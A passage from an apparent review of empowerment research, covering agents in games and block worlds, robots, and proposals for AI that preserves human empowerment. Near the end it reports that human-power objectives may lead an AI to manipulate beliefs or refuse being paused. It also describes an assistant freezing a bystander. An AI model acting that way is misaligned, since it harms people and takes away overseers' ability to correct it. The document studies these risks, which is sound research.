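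The player also often waited for a ghost to come right up behind it, because that made the ghost's next moves completely predictable. This tactic wouldn't be obvious to people playing the game, and Anthony said it was hard to predict whether staying so close to danger would be desirable elsewhere.

Anthony also tested whether empowerment measures more than the number of available moves. An agent started on top of a wall between two rooms, and in half the runs the controls in the eastern room were scrambled. The empowerment agent went into the western room in all 1,000 runs. An agent that counted moves chose much as it had without the scrambling, since scrambling the controls doesn't change the number of moves.

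### Building and using tools

In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) let agents rebuild their surroundings in a block world inspired by Minecraft. An agent could move around, pick up a block, put it down or destroy it, and it had an exact model of how the world would respond. For each possible next state, it simulated 1,000 random 15-step action sequences and counted the different places where it would end up.

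The researchers gave the same controller to three different bodies and let each act for 1,000 turns in an identical small world:

- A climbing agent dug into the ground and used the blocks to build staircases.
- A flying agent removed blocks that were in its way.
- An agent that could neither climb nor fly usually stayed where it was, because it couldn't have got back out of a hole. The places it could reach by digging still counted towards its empowerment, although going there would have trapped it.

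The climber and the flyer each had more empowerment in the world it had rebuilt than the other would have had there. The same rule thus produced structures that suited each builder's body.

Salge and colleagues then added lava, which killed any agent that came next to it. When a stream of lava cut an agent off from most of its world, the agent usually fetched a block and made a bridge, even though it chose only one action at a time. When lava spread across the surface, agents built islands, dug covered tunnels or stopped the flow with dams and trenches. None died in about 50 trials, which is compatible with a true death rate of up to about 6%. Salge and colleagues didn't run a reinforcement learner for comparison. They assumed that one penalized for touching lava would also avoid it, but argued that it would need separate rewards to build bridges or dig caves.

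Rasheed studied tools in grid worlds and in MiniHack, a set of small tasks based on the dungeon game NetHack. These agents used reinforcement learning and received an extra reward for their influence over an object when the task rarely gave rewards. Rasheed reports that they learned faster and explored more efficiently than standard reinforcement-learning agents. Rasheed also uses empowerment to compare tools by how long they stay effective, how quickly they take effect and how well they work under uncertainty. Because empowerment supplements a task here, the results provide little evidence of what an agent would do without one.

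### Groups of agents

In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) simulated agents sharing continuous worlds to study how they affect each other's empowerment, a question Capdepuy and colleagues had explored earlier. Each agent treated the others' actions as noise that reduced its own control.

In the first simulation, an elastic tendon joined the tips of two pendulums, each controlled by its own agent. Each agent controlled the torque at its pendulum's hinge and sensed only that pendulum's angle. If one agent was much stronger, it tended to swing upright and hold the other down. Agents of similar strength could get upright together, although each generally had less empowerment than a dominant agent would.

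When Shah and colleagues made the right-hand agent maximise the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own, the left-hand agent got upright in many cases where it had been too weak to do so before. They counted a pendulum as upright if it was within 1 radian (57 degrees) of vertical, so the pendulum may have been far from balanced in some of these cases.

The second simulation modelled a flock of 125 agents that moved at constant speed and tended to align with their neighbours. Without empowerment, they soon all faced the same way. When each agent steered to maximise control over its own heading, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions.

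In 2019, Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner had got a very different result from a similar principle. Their agents maximised the number of different views they could reach and formed a cohesive, aligned flock. The two models differ in several ways, but Shah and colleagues drew attention to the choice of sensors. So a simulation can show that empowerment is enough to produce a group pattern, but the pattern may depend on what the researchers let the agents sense.

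### Robots and people

Little of the evidence comes from physical robots. In 2008, Klyubin and colleagues measured the empowerment of an AIBO, Sony's robot dog, but did not use the measurement to control the robot. The AIBO lay on a desk and tilted its head to a random angle every two seconds, 1,000 times. An infrared sensor in its head measured the distance to whatever was in front. At intervals the researchers put a book in front of the sensor, which changed how tilting the head affected the reading.

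They then evolved a simple memory with two states, which changed according to the robot's latest action and reading, to make the average empowerment as high as possible. The values depended on how finely they divided the angles and distances:

- With no information about the situation, empowerment ranged from 0.52 to 2.03 bits.
- With knowledge of whether the book was there, it ranged from 0.61 to 2.15 bits.
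- With the best evolved memories, it ranged from 0.56 to 2.15 bits.

Where the book made a significant difference, the memory usually did almost as well as direct knowledge of the book. The robot's own data were therefore enough to detect something in its surroundings that mattered to its actions. However, the researchers changed only the book and gave the memory exactly two states.

Leu and colleagues (2013) worked with a robot that follows a person. The evidence on people's experience of empowerment is limited. Dari Trendafilov and Roderick Murray-Smith reported in 2013 that people in a control task associated low empowerment with frustration. According to Salge and colleagues, they also performed better when their empowerment was high. These findings fit the idea that people like to be in control, but they don't show that people choose their actions to maximise empowerment.

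### Toy worlds, chosen sensors and chosen horizons

The balancing experiments and the Pac-Man game favour empowerment because failure in them leaves the agent with little or no influence, so an agent that keeps its options open also avoids failing. Jung and colleagues acknowledged this and gave a counterexample. If the task were to hold the pendulum at a slanted angle, an agent that maximised empowerment would still move it upright.

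Klyubin and colleagues made a more limited case for such behaviour, arguing that a state with high empowerment is a good place to wait while the goal is still unknown. An agent with an upright pole can easily let it fall to the right if that turns out to be the goal, but an agent with a fallen pole can't raise it again. The experiments support this argument for systems like the pole, but they don't show that an agent would reach any particular goal.

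Choosing the horizon also involves some human judgement. Jung and colleagues looked informally for the shortest horizon that produced the desired effect in each system. They knew no better way than trial and error to set the horizon, step length and noise level together. The researchers therefore had a goal in mind when they chose the settings, even though their agents had none. A short horizon can also leave out important options. In their simulation of a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid, three-step empowerment rose at a waiting passenger's location and up to two cells away, so a taxi farther off would have had no sign of the passenger.

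In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), working outside the Hertfordshire group, trained agents in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. The agents estimated empowerment from the number of different skills they could carry out from a state, without an exact model of the game. Early in training they learned to make and use tools, and to build houses at night, when enemies appear.

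Ji and colleagues had to choose what should count as influence, and they measured it only over the contents of the agent's inventory. If they had included health, hunger and thirst, an agent could have raised its empowerment by gaining precise control over those values, for example by learning a skill that damaged its own health.

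## Empowering humans: the 2017 proposal and its uptake elsewhere

An agent can also act to raise another agent's empowerment, as one of Shah and colleagues' pendulums did for its neighbour. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) proposed that robots should do this for humans.

Isaac Asimov introduced the Three Laws in a 1942 science-fiction story. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or, by doing nothing, allow a human to come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. Salge and Polani shared these aims but saw problems with putting them into words, because robots at the time couldn't relate a word like "harm" to their sensor readings, and even lawyers argue about what the word covers. Language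 models have since weakened the first objection, but not the second. Salge and Polani also wanted something better than a kill switch, because stopping a robot in the middle of a vital task can cause harm.

### Three quantities in place of three laws

Each of their replacements is a channel capacity, and in each case the robot chooses its actions to keep the value high.

| Quantity | From | To | Closest law |
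|---|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | The human's actions | The human's later sensor readings | First (prevent harm) |
| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | The human's actions | The robot's later sensor readings | Second (obey) |
| Robot empowerment | The robot's actions | The robot's later sensor readings | Third (self-protection) |

A robot that breaks down can't influence anything, so one that maintains its own empowerment tends to stay intact. Injuring, trapping or obstructing a person reduces that person's empowerment. Transfer empowerment is high when the robot stays where the person can affect it and responds consistently to what they do. Salge and Polani claimed only that transfer empowerment captures some aspects of obedience, since it doesn't involve understanding orders.

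To illustrate the quantities, they computed each one for every position the robot could take in a simple two-dimensional simulation, producing a map of where the robot would prefer to be. In one scenario, a laser beam bars a person's way, but the robot can block it with its body without being damaged. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam near the wall, because the person can then walk past the barrier. This preference arises without a programmed rule about lasers, and only when the person is close enough to get past. The map also has low values right beside the person, where the robot would be in the way.

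For transfer empowerment, Salge and Polani gave the robot a safety mechanism that switches it off when it comes too close to the person. The values are slightly higher in a ring at the switch-off distance, where the person can stop the robot by stepping towards it or let it run by stepping away. In another version, the robot copies the person's movements whenever it can see them, and the values are high across much of the area within sight. Salge and Polani called this "operational proximity", which needn't mean physical closeness. A person could also learn how the robot reacts and direct it with gestures.

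The reverse quantity, from the robot's actions to the person's senses, would also keep a robot near its user. But control over a shared variable is limited, so if one agent fully determines where the robot stands, the other can't influence it. On the maps, transfer empowerment rises around the person just where the robot's own empowerment starts to fall. Rewarding the robot for its influence over the person would therefore encourage it to take control away from them. Salge and Polani also considered who would have to adapt, since some of the influence passes through the receiving agent's reactions and grows if that agent reacts consistently. A robot can adjust its reactions, but people shouldn't have to make themselves predictable for a robot.

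### The game companion

In 2016, Christian Guckelsberger, Salge and Simon Colton had used transfer in the reverse direction, from a companion's actions to the player's senses, in a dungeon game similar to NetHack. The computer-controlled companion maximised a weighted sum of this transfer, its own empowerment and the player's empowerment.

According to Salge and Polani, a companion guided only by its own empowerment would not enter a narrow corridor, where it would have few moves. With the transfer term, it followed the player through. It avoided standing directly beside the player, where it would block a move, and it killed enemies that were about to shoot the player. When two enemies threatened both of them, the companion first avoided being killed, then rescued the player, and finally defended itself.

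In one simulation, the player could kill the companion with an arrow. The companion's forward model treated all the player's actions as equally likely, including a fatal shot, so the companion kept out of the line of fire and tended to avoid the player. The researchers then added a "trust" assumption to the model, that the player would never take an action that left the companion with no empowerment. This made the companion less inclined to flee. However, the companion did not learn this trust; the researchers built it in, so it would not protect the companion from a player who did mean harm.

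### Difficulties and replies

A robot that looks a few steps ahead can stop someone from falling into a pit, but it can't recognise a restriction that will benefit people later. Salge and Polani compared such restrictions to environmental law, which limits what people may do now to prevent long-term damage. They wrote that their method is best suited to short interactions in which the robot must avoid getting in the way. Longer horizons are possible in principle, but would need methods that work on several time scales.

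The robot also has to recognise the person and model what they can do and perceive. Salge and Polani admitted that this is hard, but argued that even a very simplified model would carry over to many situations. If the model of the person's senses includes only their position, the robot will protect only their freedom of movement.

Unpredictable people lower a robot's empowerment, so a robot that maximises it tends to keep away from them, especially while it is learning how they behave. As remedies, Salge and Polani proposed better models of people, the trust assumption and the transfer term, which draws the robot back towards people. They also suggested that an autonomous robot would need a period of socialisation, as young animals and humans do, before anyone could be confident of its safety. Leu and colleagues' physical robot doesn't test these remedies. It followed a person by a fixed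 rule and used only its own empowerment, to keep clear of walls and narrow passages.

The companion that saved itself before the player departed from the order of Asimov's laws. Salge and Polani defended its choice, arguing that the player had health to spare and lost little while keeping a companion. A strict ranking would also work badly, because some action can nearly always raise human empowerment slightly, so the robot would never get to the other two quantities. A weighted sum avoids this, but the weights are arbitrary. Salge and Polani conjectured that a robot that maximised human empowerment over a long enough horizon would protect itself and stay responsive anyway, since people have more options when their robots work. They did not test this, and it depends on long horizons that their method can't yet handle.

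They said the three quantities were not a complete or sufficient account of ethical robot behaviour. They treated safety, compliance and robustness as secondary to the robot's main task.

### Work by members and co-authors

Salge, Glackin and Polani's 2013 introduction has served as a textbook for the field, and four of the outside papers discussed below cite it. Salge also took the subject abroad. By 2017 he was affiliated with both Hertfordshire and New York University's Game Innovation Lab.

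In 2020, Polani and Tiomkin co-wrote *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment* with Yuqing Du, Anca Dragan of UC Berkeley and others. The paper added human empowerment to an assistant's reward. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig point out in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) that the assistant used the variety of reachable final states as a stand-in for the channel capacity. Also in 2020, Salge co-wrote a paper with Tessa van der Heiden and others on using "social empowerment" to help agents coordinate.

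Polani also co-authored *Active Inference* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026), which applies empowerment to an AI agent's own agency instead of a person's. The agent starts in a maze with cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other. It can enter either arm, where it then has to stay, or first visit a cue that reveals where the cheese is. At the start it can't tell the arms apart, so it has two distinguishable choices, or 1 bit of empowerment. This falls to zero if it enters an arm and rises to 1.58 bits, or three distinguishable choices, if it visits the cue.

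Wilson and colleagues call these intermediate, zero and high agency. They conclude that as empowerment rises, AI governance must shift from external constraints to influencing the system's preferences, but the experiment doesn't test governance. An agent that visits the cue and then takes the cheese passes through all three levels, so the numbers reflect its situation as much as the agent.

### Assistants that empower their users

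Outside the group, Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende used neural networks to estimate empowerment in 2015. They computed a bound on the mutual information instead of its exact value, which was much faster and needed no explicit forward model.

Many recent papers use "effective empowerment", the information that an agent's actions share with later states when the agent behaves as it normally does. This is easier to estimate because it doesn't require finding the best mix of actions, but it measures the agent's actual influence rather than its potential influence.

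Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to a coding assistant. None of them belongs to the Hertfordshire group, although their co-author Dragan had worked with Polani on AvE. They wanted the assistant to write the obvious parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. To create training examples, they cut existing programs at random points and used a language model to estimate the probability of the text that followed. Each example continued for as long as the probability of the whole stretch stayed above a threshold.

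The connection to empowerment is indirect. The amount of information a piece of text gives about the future can't exceed the uncertainty about the text itself, so predictable text must have low effective empowerment. Unpredictable text can also have low effective empowerment, because it may not affect the rest of the program.

In a double-blind study, 14 of 18 participants said they would rather use this assistant than an untrained one limited to 20 tokens (word fragments) per suggestion. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions and 6.2% of the other's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. They did not rate its suggestions as significantly more relevant. The trained assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and they were about half as long, so some of the preference may reflect fewer interruptions rather than better stopping points. Ellis and colleagues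 also ran tests with a language model in the programmer's place, and the trained assistant led to more correct programs there, even when compared with assistants limited to ten tokens. All the tests used competitive programming problems.

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) measured the effective empowerment of AI agents themselves in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*. This is difficult in text because different sentences can describe the same situation. Their method, EELMA, first converts text into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then learns to predict later observations, once from the current observation alone and once from that observation and the agent's action. The difference between the two predictions gives the estimate.

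Song and colleagues estimated empowerment in text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could also compute it directly. The rank correlation between the estimates and the computed values was 0.80 to 0.94. Empowerment also correlated strongly with task performance in games, web browsing and tool use. They propose it as a measure of capability that doesn't require anyone to design tasks. It could help detect an AI agent that is gaining influence, but it doesn't measure how much influence people keep.

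The benchmark *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether AI assistants support human agency. It cites empowerment as a related notion but does not measure agency in bits. In one set of tests, an assistant scores well if it helps a user learn without giving away the answer.

### Helping one person at another's expense

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied what happens to a bystander when an assistant serves someone else. In 400 random layouts on a 5 × 5 grid, a user and a bystander each headed for a goal, and a new goal appeared whenever they reached one. The assistant could move boxes that blocked their way. Yang and colleagues trained it either to raise the user's effective empowerment over three steps or to infer the user's goal and help with it. They counted the bystander as disempowered if its empowerment was lower than with an assistant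 that acted at random.

| What the assistant could do | Bystander disempowered: assistant raises user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered: assistant infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants stayed on the bystander's goal. Others left a bystander trapped in a corner because opening the way didn't benefit the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander so often because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment calculation assumed from the start that the bystander would move at random, so freezing them brought less benefit. The definition counts any loss of influence, however small, so the percentages show how often bystanders lost influence but not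 how much they lost.

Yang and colleagues also tried maximising the sum of both people's empowerment, citing the social empowerment paper that Salge co-wrote. They looked at 106 layouts in which the ordinary empowerment assistant had disempowered the bystander. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user did worse at reaching goals, and there was no principled way to choose how much weight each person should get.

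### Influence and the ability to attain goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, cite the 2017 proposal and object that channel capacity has no clear interpretation in terms of people's ability to attain goals. Their alternative considers many goals that a person might have. For each goal g, the robot estimates C(g), the probability that the person would reach it if they tried, with a discount for delay. The person's power in bits is

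I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all the possible goals and ζ is a number above 1 that favours reliable control. They suggest ζ = 2. If one ignores delay, a person who can be sure of reaching either of two goals then has 1 bit of power. A person with an even chance of reaching each of four goals has log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits.

Heitzig and Potham combine several people's power using −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), which gives more weight to those with little power. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each score 1 in total, while one person with 4 bits and another with none score −0.09. This is one possible way to set the weights, although the designer still has to choose ξ.

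*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) lists manipulating people's beliefs and sometimes refusing to be paused or destroyed as possible side effects of such objectives. It notes that these occur only when they increase total human power, and leaves open whether they are undesirable. Salge and Polani had expected that human empowerment over long horizons would lead a robot to protect itself, and refusing to be paused is a less welcome form of the same behaviour.

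In their November 2026 paper, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved that maximising empowerment can leave a person unable to attain any of their goals. In their example, a person has four possible goals and three time steps. The robot can either give them control of a board with seven switches unrelated to any goal, or freeze the board and let them move to the goals. With the board, the person has eight options at each step, so their empowerment is 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. If the board is frozen, they can reach one of four goals at one of three times, or none at all. These 13 possible histories give 3.70 bits, so a robot that maximises human empowerment would choose the board.

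The robot would make the same choice if only the final reading counted, as in Klyubin and colleagues' basic definition, because the board can end up in 64 settings (6 bits) and the person in only five places (2.32 bits).

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues placed a third quantity, "goal revelation", between empowerment and the ability to attain goals. It is the mutual information between a person's goal and what happens next, or how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching. It can't exceed empowerment, because a goal affects the world only through the person's actions. Its minimum rises with the person's ability to attain their goals, because when people reliably get what they want, an observer can infer their goals from the outcomes. Goal revelation is zero with the switchboard, and 2 bits when the person can reach the goals, which is the maximum for four equally likely goals.

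However, high goal revelation doesn't guarantee success. Suppose an interface fulfils either of two goals 90% of the time, and someone rewires it so that each command produces the other's result. A person who keeps using the old commands never gets what they want, but an observer can infer the goal as well as before, so goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared empowerment and goal revelation in 1,000 random environments where every outcome was a possible goal, which ruled out cases like the switchboard. Even there, the best state was the same under both quantities only 57.8% of the time. The researchers do not claim that either quantity, or Heitzig and Potham's measure, is by itself a safe objective for an AI system.
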